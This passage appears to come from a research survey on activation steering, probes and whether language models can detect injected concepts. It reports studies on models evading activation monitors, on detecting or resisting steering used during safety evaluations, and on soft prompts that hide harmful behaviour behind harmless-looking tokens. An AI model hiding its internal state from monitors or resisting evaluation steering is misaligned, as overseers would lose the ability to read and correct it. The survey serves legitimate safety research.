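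Probing was still useful for deciding which finished answers to trust. When the model could decline 30% of the puzzles, a probe that read the reasoning up to the final answer raised accuracy on the rest from 88.4% to 92.6%. The steering result is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because the tests were small and the directions came from older probes rather than the one that read the first 48 tokens.

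Probe weights can steer badly because a good probe also corrects for features other than the one it detects. Suppose the first number in an activation reflects both how polite a text is and how long it is, while the second reflects only its length. A good probe for politeness subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its weights are (1, −1). Polite and impolite texts of the same average length differ only along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights therefore lowers the second number as much as it raises the first, even though the second has nothing to do with politeness. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the general point that the weights that best separate two classes and the direction along which the classes differ are usually different vectors.

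A difference of means avoids this problem, but *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable variable may still have no causal effect on the output. Correctness is also hard to steer because each puzzle needs a different chain of deductions. Adding the same vector for every puzzle can't supply those deductions, even if the vector reliably marks the runs in which the model got them right. Kirin's guess is that nothing in training connects these directions to the outcome, so the connection would have to be trained in. In a short attempt to train it in, adding the chosen direction changed accuracy by only 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

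Other experiments found the same gap between reading and steering:

- *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compared four models on predicting the next event in a story from activations. Probes worked best on Gemma, but in a pilot Gemma did not respond as intended to steering along a probe's direction, while OLMo did.
- *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested directions for choosing which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The difference of means separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 for steering. An average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight conditions.

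The second experiment also shows how a feedback loop could fail. In one setting, an automatic checker gave the steered text a score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. A controller that relied on such a score could keep steering a model that had stopped producing sensible text.

One remedy is to look for directions that work for both reading and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts a probe to the directions that have the largest effect on later computation. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the restricted probes steered much better than ordinary ones, often about as well as difference-of-means vectors. A loop can also use separate vectors, the best probe as w and the best steering vector as v.

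### Giving a model the controls

The model can also act as its own controller. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B tools for steering themselves with 40 vectors. Each vector was the difference between mean activations on stories narrated in a given state, such as calm or melancholy, and mean activations on neutral stories. One tool call applied a named vector at a chosen strength, and another cleared all effects. Sauers and colleagues had earlier given Kimi K2 a similar tool that used a sparse-autoencoder feature.

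In free exploration, both models most often chose the vectors named "creative", "focused" and "curious". A model's first choice can reflect only the vector's name, so the researchers also ran a placebo arm, in which the tools did nothing. The models often wrote as if intoxicated in the placebo arm too, so their descriptions of the effects are poor evidence. With real steering, Qwen3-8B chose negative vectors such as "melancholic" about three times as often as with the placebo. Qwen3-32B showed no significant difference. The researchers do not know why Qwen3-8B did this. Steering may simply make a model more likely to write words that match its current vector.

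A useful controller must be able to detect its own state. To test whether a model can do this, Black and Bloom applied an unnamed steering vector to part of a prewritten conversation, switched it off, and asked the model to pick the vector from ten descriptions. They then repeated the question after removing the steering from the key-value cache. The text was identical, so any difference had to come from the cached keys and values. The steered cache raised the probability of the right answer by 14.3 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 8.2 for Qwen3-8B, from a baseline near the 10% chance level. About 4.5 points of the larger model's gain came from adding an essay to the prompt arguing that models can detect such changes. For some vectors, the probability remained at or below chance.

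This limited information did not help the models steer themselves well. Neither model used the tools in about 1,000 runs on school maths problems where using them was optional. When the prompt required tool use, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 points, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed. Qwen3-8B did use the tools when a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, in up to 68% of runs if the user was sarcastic. Its second most common choice in these runs was "dumbed_down", which it never chose in free exploration.

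In early runs, the models often steered themselves so strongly that they got stuck in repetitive text and could no longer produce the tool call that cleared the steering. An ordinary controller runs outside the system it controls, so it still works after a bad correction, but here the same network had to choose the steering strength and recover from its effects. The researchers added an outside monitor that cleared the steering the first time the text broke down and ended the session the second time.

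Most of the experiments took two or three days at a hackathon, and AI tools wrote much of the code, so the researchers warn that the results are rough. The speed of the work also means that anyone with an open model and a few days can build a self-steering agent, with or without such a monitor.

### Learning from a score alone

In neurofeedback experiments, people see a measure of their own brain activity, such as a circle that grows or shrinks, and try to change it without knowing what it measures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives language models a similar task. The program never injects a vector, so any control has to come from the model's own computation.

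The model has to write the same sentence on every turn. A probe reads the average activation over that sentence and estimates, for example, the probability that its sentiment is positive. The program converts this estimate to a score from 0 to 100, and the model is told to maximise the score but not how it is calculated. Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could control their activations in a related task, but those models saw labelled example sentences, so they could succeed by writing, or preparing to write, a sentence that resembled the examples. Fixing the sentence and hiding the scoring rule prevents this.

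Aoki and colleagues ran 50 turns per session on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using probes for sentiment, morality and truth at five layers. They rewarded one label in some sessions and the opposite label in others, and gave random scores in the rest. For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the turns in all three conditions, so the rise alone is not evidence of control. At the last turn, the two rewarded conditions differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, which covered both the probe and the model's own judgement of the sentence. Every effect was small, less than half a standard deviation on the probe measure.

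Even these differences may not reflect control. If the probe's output drifts upwards regardless of the feedback, a session that rewards positive sentiment will show the model rising scores, and one that rewards negative sentiment will show it falling scores. High scores resemble praise, which could make the activations more positive without any attempt to regulate them. This would fit the results, since 24 of the 45 significant tests were for sentiment and only 8 were for truth.

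The test was also hard. The models always chose the most likely token and had to repeat one sentence, so they had little opportunity to try different strategies. Aoki and colleagues accept that failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. They propose it as an early warning, because a model that could reliably change a probe's reading while writing the same words might also be able to hide its internal state from a monitor.

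## What does an injected vector do inside the model, and can the model tell?

To regulate its own activations, a model would need to detect them. Researchers can test whether it can by adding a known steering vector and asking the model about it. The model's ability to report the vector depends partly on what remains of it when the model answers.

### What later layers do to the vector

An injected vector tends to make up a smaller share of the residual stream in later layers, because activation norms grow with depth. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the norms grow rapidly in the early layers and again near the output.

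Later layers also partly cancel the vector. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared steered and unsteered runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each layer. The difference along the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially across layers, and the steered activations turned back towards the unsteered ones. But some of the vector must usually survive, because steering in the subtraction experiments described earlier worked only if the vector stayed in place until late layers.

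The changes a vector causes can point in quite different directions from the vector itself. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained separate vectors for different layers to improve a model's reasoning, and the vectors worked about equally well. The change caused by an early layer's vector soon lay almost at right angles to the vector trained for a later layer, so the two seem to work through different mechanisms, rather than the early vector turning into the later one.

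### Why strong injection makes a model repeat itself

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a simplified model that turns an activation directly into logits. Adding αv to the activation raises each token's logit by αM, where M measures how much more likely the token is in texts about the concept than in other texts. A token's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times e^(αM).

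Suppose we steer towards weddings, and the model is choosing between three words.

| Strength α | "the" (M = 0) | "party" (M = 1) | "wedding" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

As the steering strength increases, "party" first becomes more likely and then loses probability to "wedding". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall this way and that only those with the highest M keep gaining. Words outside the concept peak at lower strengths than words belonging to it, so at some strengths the concept is prominent and the model still has many words to choose from. The peaks fall at different strengths for different texts, which helps explain why a single strength often works poorly. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words and that each text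 is about only one concept, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions.

In a real transformer, a strong vector leaves little of the original activation after normalisation. As α grows, the next-token probabilities therefore approach fixed values, and the same few tokens become the most likely whatever the prompt. The model repeats these tokens, and each repetition probably makes the next more likely because it stays in the context.

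### Asking Claude about an injected concept

In concept injection, the experimenter adds a known concept's steering vector to the model's activations and tests whether the model reports the concept. Lindsey (2026) used this method on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make the vector for each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

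The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model remained coherent, reported the injection before naming the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a steered model that had already written about bread could infer the concept from its own text.

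Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, at a strength of 2 or 4. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and other Claude models did worse.

The failures varied with injection strength. The model usually did not report weak injections. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, it denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. With stronger injections, it often talked about the concept without answering the question, and at very high strengths its text became garbled. When the vector was injected in late layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept first and only then reported noticing something odd.

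Lindsey ran several controls:

- **Unrelated questions.** The same vectors did not make the model say "yes" more often to questions whose answer was clearly no.
- **Another chance to mention the concept.** A steered model might claim to detect an injection just so that it could talk about the concept. A revised prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of trials.
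- **Random vectors.** These had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

The explanation in the prompt helped considerably. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

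Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier activations. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident, but accepted it as intentional when Lindsey had also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word.

### A detection circuit in an open model

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the computation behind these reports in Gemma3-27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. At strength 4, the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials, with no false positives.

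They found a two-stage circuit in the model's MLPs. The later stage consists of features they call "gates", which promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. The earlier stage consists of "evidence carriers", which become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. The model therefore answers "No" unless enough carriers suppress the gates. Some carriers respond to particular concepts, and others to general features of text such as interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group is essential.

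Interventions on the gates support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset the strongest gates in steered runs to their unsteered values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the steered values into unsteered runs made the model falsely report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

The base model, trained only to continue text, could not detect injections. It reported one in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without. Macar and colleagues describe the circuit as absent from this model, although the circuit's main gate did show a much weaker version of its usual response. They also tested public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of training. Reliable detection was absent after fine-tuning on example answers and first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

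Later training may also teach models to deny having internal states. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate for vectors injected at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

Macar and colleagues got even better results by training a vector on 400 concepts to make the model report injections correctly, then adding it to one layer on every trial. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the share of trials in which the model also named the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The vector was the same with or without an injection, so the information needed to tell the difference had to come from the model's own processing.

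### Detecting an injection that has already ended

In the experiments described so far, the injection was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct only while it processed a fixed opening exchange, then switched off the steering and asked whether a concept had been injected. Information about the injection could therefore reach the answer only through the key-value cache. Black and Bloom's self-steering study relied on a similar comparison.

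With a simple prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how the cache carries earlier states forward. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

A lens that converts activations into token probabilities showed a much stronger signal inside the model than in its output. The probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 and approached 100% around layer 60, but the last two or three layers suppressed it. A model's activations can therefore carry information about an injection even when its output is a denial.

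The effect of the wording is hard to interpret. Answers to a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" were correct 68% to 84% of the time, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Accuracy was highest with a page of meaningless filler text. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, a model might answer this question correctly only because the concept is active, without detecting that anyone put it there. The explanatory document also had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

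### Is the model just more likely to say yes?

Hahami and colleagues found that a general bias towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detection in Llama-3.1-8B. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect a strong injection at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injection made it more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the injection question and by 3.22 on factual questions like this one. Across all layers and strengths, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999.

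This bias can be almost invisible in probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.001%, adding 3 to its logit raises that to only 0.02%. Easy factual questions can therefore seem unaffected even when the bias is large, so comparing changes in odds is a fairer test.

An earlier blog post, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, has figures for this comparison in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With an explanatory prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of reporting an injection from 0.757% to 53.1%, about a 150-fold increase in the odds. On control questions with the same prompt, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, about fivefold. A general bias toward "yes" can't account for that difference. But with the short prompt, the odds on the injection question rose only about 3.5-fold, so that result alone would be weak evidence of detection.

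Questions that leave the model unsure are a harder test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked some that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted the answers by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions it shifted them more than it shifted the reports of injection. With their explanatory document, however, the reports shifted by 39.1 points, more than the largest shift in the answers.

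Macar and colleagues tested the simplest version of the bias explanation, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. Reversing such a vector should push the model towards "no". For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, they subtracted one vector from the other and injected both the result and its reverse. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

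Another solution is to ask a question without a yes-or-no answer. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It could do neither when the vector was injected in later layers. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer shifted attention towards the altered sentence. The model might therefore find the sentence because unusual activations attract attention, which would not require a separate representation of its own state.

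### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect an anomaly without recognising its content. They injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%.

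When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more of the wrong guesses to be related to it. Three other results also separate detecting an injection from identifying it:

- When the experimenters put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, correct naming improved more than detection.
- When they stopped steering before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in middle and late layers.
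- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came as late as the 43rd word on average.

This pattern suggests that the model first detects that something is wrong and guesses what it is. Continued steering then sometimes pushes the right word into the answer. Macar and colleagues also found largely separate mechanisms for detection and identification.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer some evidence that the model has information about which concept was injected. They asked Qwen-32B to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine and measured its preferences near the last layer. With the best prompt, those preferences carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the injected concept, but never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows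 only that the concept remains active, which could make the model favour its number without recognising that it was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the objection.

Controls in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments also show that the raw rate at which a model reports being injected overstates its ability to detect injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. Even at a layer where the two questions gave different results, the steered model reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. In 16.3% of coherent trials, it answered "yes" to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports about its own injection were more common than either of these answers, so some detection remains after allowing for a bias toward saying yes.

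### An injected state or merely an unusual one?

A prompt can also put a model into an unusual state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not directly change its activations. A model that specifically detects direct changes to its activations should distinguish this condition from an injection.

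Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result, with few false positives on ordinary prompts. But they also reported injections when the prompt had caused the obsession. They may have done so because their only choices were an injection or nothing unusual, so the researchers added a third, "the text was manipulated". Llama then performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed this version.

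These results undermine the claim that models detect injections as injections. They don't rule out every form of self-monitoring, because a model might represent its own state accurately without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues make this point, but argue that accurate reports are not enough to establish introspection. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is too long could be accurate without representing the model's state in any richer sense.

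Vector length alone can't explain the existing results, since random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors of the same length. The two-stage circuit is also more complicated than a length check. But the circuit could still be a general detector of unusual activations, and that explanation best fits all of these experiments. Researchers could test it directly by checking whether the obsession prompt suppresses the same gates as an injection does.

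### Returning to the topic under steering

Some models respond to steering without being asked about it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered ordinary how-to questions. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while a vector steered it towards body positions throughout its response. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100 for relevance, up from 0, although it included a stray reference to optics.

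The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. For each vector, they chose a strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, and they counted only answers in which the model explicitly started again. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved its score in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) each improved in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The largest model's advantage might come from its size, architecture or training. The count also leaves out answers in which a model drifts back to the topic without announcing it.

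Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, without the model detecting a vector. McKenzie and colleagues showed this by giving the off-topic beginnings of answers to the same model without steering. The vector made recovery harder. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

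It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the vector is still pushing it off topic. In a separate test, steered answers scored 8.7 for relevance when they started from scratch and 30.4 when they continued an on-topic passage written without steering. The text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5, so on-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process. The repetition penalty used in the experiments, which makes words less likely once they have appeared, may also have helped by discouraging the off-topic words the model used before correcting itself.

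Some evidence suggests that the model's internal processing contributes to its corrections. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing comparable random features did not. But the set of features is mixed, and the researchers do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

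Prompting had a larger effect. An instruction to stop and return to the topic after drifting raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### When steering is part of the test

Researchers also use steering to study how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect that it is being evaluated. They can subtract a vector linked to that suspicion and assume that the model is otherwise unchanged. But a model that detects the injection has a new reason to suspect a test. Steered activations almost surely differ from those any prompt would produce, so later layers have a difference they could in principle detect.

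Current models probably seldom notice or resist an injection under ordinary prompts. Opus 4.1 rarely identified one without an explanation of the experiment, and Llama-3.3-70B rarely corrected itself. But a test can change these rates by accident. Removing the refusal direction, a common step in safety research, made Gemma much more likely to report injections, and an instruction to stay on topic could make a model resist the steering. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%. A model can also have a strong "yes" signal in its middle layers and still answer "no", so its denial doesn't establish that the injection went undetected.

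Resistance can also distort an average score. An answer that follows the vector for a paragraph and then abandons it may score the same as one the vector barely affected. Scoring the text before and after a restart separately would reveal the difference. McKenzie and colleagues used vectors for irrelevant topics, so it is still unknown how often models resist steering towards honesty or harmful behaviour.

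Injecting a vector can make a model say false things about itself, such as that it has hands. Evaluators who question a steered model about itself should therefore include questions with known answers and repeat the test with an unrelated concept vector of the same length. If that vector changes the answers as much as the intended one, the test has probably measured the effect of disturbing the model rather than of the intended concept.

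## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

Side effects of steering are common, though a steered model claiming to have hands is an odd example. Steering a model towards shorter answers may also make it explain less, which a developer won't notice without checking. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, from using analogies to detecting harmful intent, and tested how steering each one affected all the others.

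### How to compute one cell of the matrix

The researchers call their table of results a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a behaviour they steered, each column is a behaviour they measured, and each cell gives the effect of steering the row's behaviour on the column's behaviour.

They used three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector as the difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts, then added it at every token position in one middle layer. Some vectors did not reliably change their target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable vectors for the three models, respectively. All 67 behaviours remained as columns.

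Some behaviours, such as writing secure code, can appear only in certain kinds of task, so the researchers wrote six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The steered model answered each prompt four times at each of five strengths. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, judged every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so it can be a fraction.

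Suppose we steer initiative and measure how much the model uses examples. A negative strength pushes against initiative. On one prompt, the scores might be:

| Steering strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for using examples | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The best-fitting straight line through these points has a slope of

(−2 × 1.8 − 1 × 1.9 + 0 × 2.0 + 1 × 2.2 + 2 × 2.1) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 0.09,

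so each unit of strength adds 0.09 points. The researchers compute this slope for each of the 96 prompts and take the average. If the average is 0.05, they multiply it by the width of the range of strengths, which is 4 here, and report a side effect of 0.2 points. This is the change from the strongest steering against initiative to the strongest steering towards it. A developer who steers in only one direction should expect about half as much.

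For each vector, the researchers chose the widest range of strengths that kept the text coherent. They tested whether the 96 slopes differed consistently from zero, using a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant slopes below 5%. The procedure used about 128,000 answers per model.

### Many side effects, few patterns

Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, an increase in initiative when the researchers steered towards explaining policies clearly. Some vectors had many more side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

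These changes don't seem to come from disturbing the model in general. A random vector at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, though this small control used six cells and one random seed. Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods provides separate evidence. Weak steering sometimes improved a measure unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, whereas the effect of a general disturbance should not depend on the vector's sign.

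A single pattern, running from elaboration to terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in stages are at one end, and minimal answers and punchy advertising copy are at the other. Steering towards a behaviour at one end tends to strengthen the others at that end and weaken those at the opposite end.

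Steering apparently changes how much the model elaborates, which then affects many behaviours at once. Longer answers have more room for examples and suggestions, but length alone explained at most 19% of the variance, and the pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for the judge's usual response to length. The judge also doesn't treat the 67 behaviours as one, because in unsteered answers the leading pattern explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance in scores.

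Controlling verbosity would still leave many side effects, because between 43% and 50% of the significant effects were due more to other causes than to verbosity. On the two Gemma models, these included most of the effects on the core safety behaviours, so a check for unusually long or short answers would tend to miss them.

### When the effect depends on which behaviour is steered

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer includes doubts, while an answer full of doubts leaves less room for substance. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours where both were significant. When the researchers split the prompts randomly into halves, 95% to 100% of these opposite-sign pairs kept both signs in both halves,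 so few of them are likely to be noise.

Asymmetric pairs are a problem for a common safety check, which compares a new vector with the vectors for behaviours the developer wants to leave unchanged. The check usually uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to a length of 1. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

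Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of thoroughness on uncertainty disclosure and for the reverse effect. If the true effects are 0.3 and −0.3, a prediction of 0.3 has the wrong sign for one of them, and a prediction of 0 is wrong for both. A different similarity measure would not help, because similarity is always symmetric.

Ong and colleagues tested how well similarity predicted the effects of steering each behaviour they had left out of the fit. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models. The best of several variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so a developer would need the measured matrix to choose one. Similarity to the refusal direction did no better at predicting effects on refusal.

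Asymmetry explains only part of these poor results. The asymmetric part of the matrix made up 35% to 41% of the sum of its squared cells, so a perfect symmetric score could have explained much more than 23%. Similarity also does not account for what later layers do with the injected vector. And it uses the vector that produces a behaviour to stand for the model's internal representation of that behaviour, although the best directions for steering and for reading are often different.

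### Forecasting side effects without steering

The researchers' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. It uses a steering vector for the one being steered and a probe for the one that might change. The method has four steps:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers from the model. Record the activations at the layer where the vector would enter and at another layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score every answer.
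2. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r to predict the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W, the propagation map, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. To forecast the effect of a steering vector v, compute r·(Wv). A positive result means that the behaviour should increase, and a negative one that it should decrease.

For example, suppose the first behaviour's steering vector v is (1, 0) and the other behaviour's probe r is (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.2, which predicts that steering the first behaviour will increase the other. But if the layers in between turn v into (0.5, −0.4), the dot product becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = −0.3, which predicts a decrease. The effect of steering the other behaviour on the first depends on the other behaviour's vector and the first behaviour's probe, so its forecast can have a different sign.

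The researchers tested the method by withholding the measured side effects of one behaviour at a time and predicting them. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right for 68%, 78% and 71% on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

This is a smaller advance than it appears over cosine similarity, which got the direction right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time among its own top tenth of predictions. The difference was not statistically significant on any model. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a vector. For newly steered behaviours, its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

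The method is much worse at finding the largest side effects. Of the five behaviours it picked to check for each vector, only 25% to 34% had effects in the largest tenth. Picking the behaviours that other vectors had changed most raised this to 42% to 54%. That requires a matrix of effects measured earlier, but a developer who has one could use it to choose which behaviours to check and use the forecast to predict the direction of each change.

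Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the same probes to the real change in activations, the rankings were usually only a little better, though on Qwen they were slightly worse. The probes were trained on ordinary text, so they may be inaccurate on the unusual activations that steering produces.

### How far the measurements apply

The largest of the three models has 12 billion parameters, and all the vectors were differences of means. Trained vectors may have fewer side effects, since Yang and colleagues found that trained interventions generally balanced intended and unintended changes better than those computed without training. The matrix also describes steering up to the point where text starts to break down, and many applications don't need steering that strong.

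A more basic concern is that the scores may not match human judgement. A second judge from another model family ranked answers almost the same way as the first, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation reached their threshold of 0.70 for only four. It ranged from 0.30 for the least consistent behaviour to nearly perfect for empathy. For some behaviours, the two judges may be applying similar criteria that people would not recognise, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single cell.

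### The nearest words to a soft prompt

A soft prompt consists of vectors in the same space as word embeddings, so we can replace each one with the nearest real token and read the result. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the result can be completely misleading, even though it makes a soft prompt look easier to inspect than a steering vector.

Researchers trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, with an extra term in the loss that kept the vectors close to the embeddings of a chosen text. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large collection of text. The words nearest to the trained vectors overlapped with the chosen text by 86% to 98% on average, depending on the task. Accuracy was only 0.6% to 2.3% lower than with soft prompts trained without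 the extra term.

One of these soft prompts sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although the words nearest its vectors formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another classified film reviews about as well as an unrestricted prompt, though its nearest words were a line of computer code. Keeping the vectors close to a correct description of the task worked no better than keeping them close to irrelevant text.

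This is possible because each token is the nearest one to a whole region of the space. A vector can move within that region and change what the model does while its nearest token stays the same. The loss in accuracy was smallest in the largest model tested. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that small differences at the input can affect the output more when a model has more layers.

The researchers warn that someone could hide a harmful soft prompt behind a harmless description. For example, a company might sell a prompt that ranks job applicants and disadvantages a minority group, even though the prompt's nearest words describe a fair procedure. The experiment shows that such prompts can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, because the researchers deliberately trained theirs to resemble the wrong text.

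Ordinary soft prompts have the opposite problem, because their nearest words are usually meaningless. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) calls these words gibberish and reports that using them as a text prompt loses all the improvement the soft prompt gave, as happened with Akar's soft suffixes.

Asking a model to describe the soft prompt works better. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) used a version of Patchscopes to get task descriptions from soft prompts. For prompts trained for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the descriptions revealed unintended biases learned from the training data.

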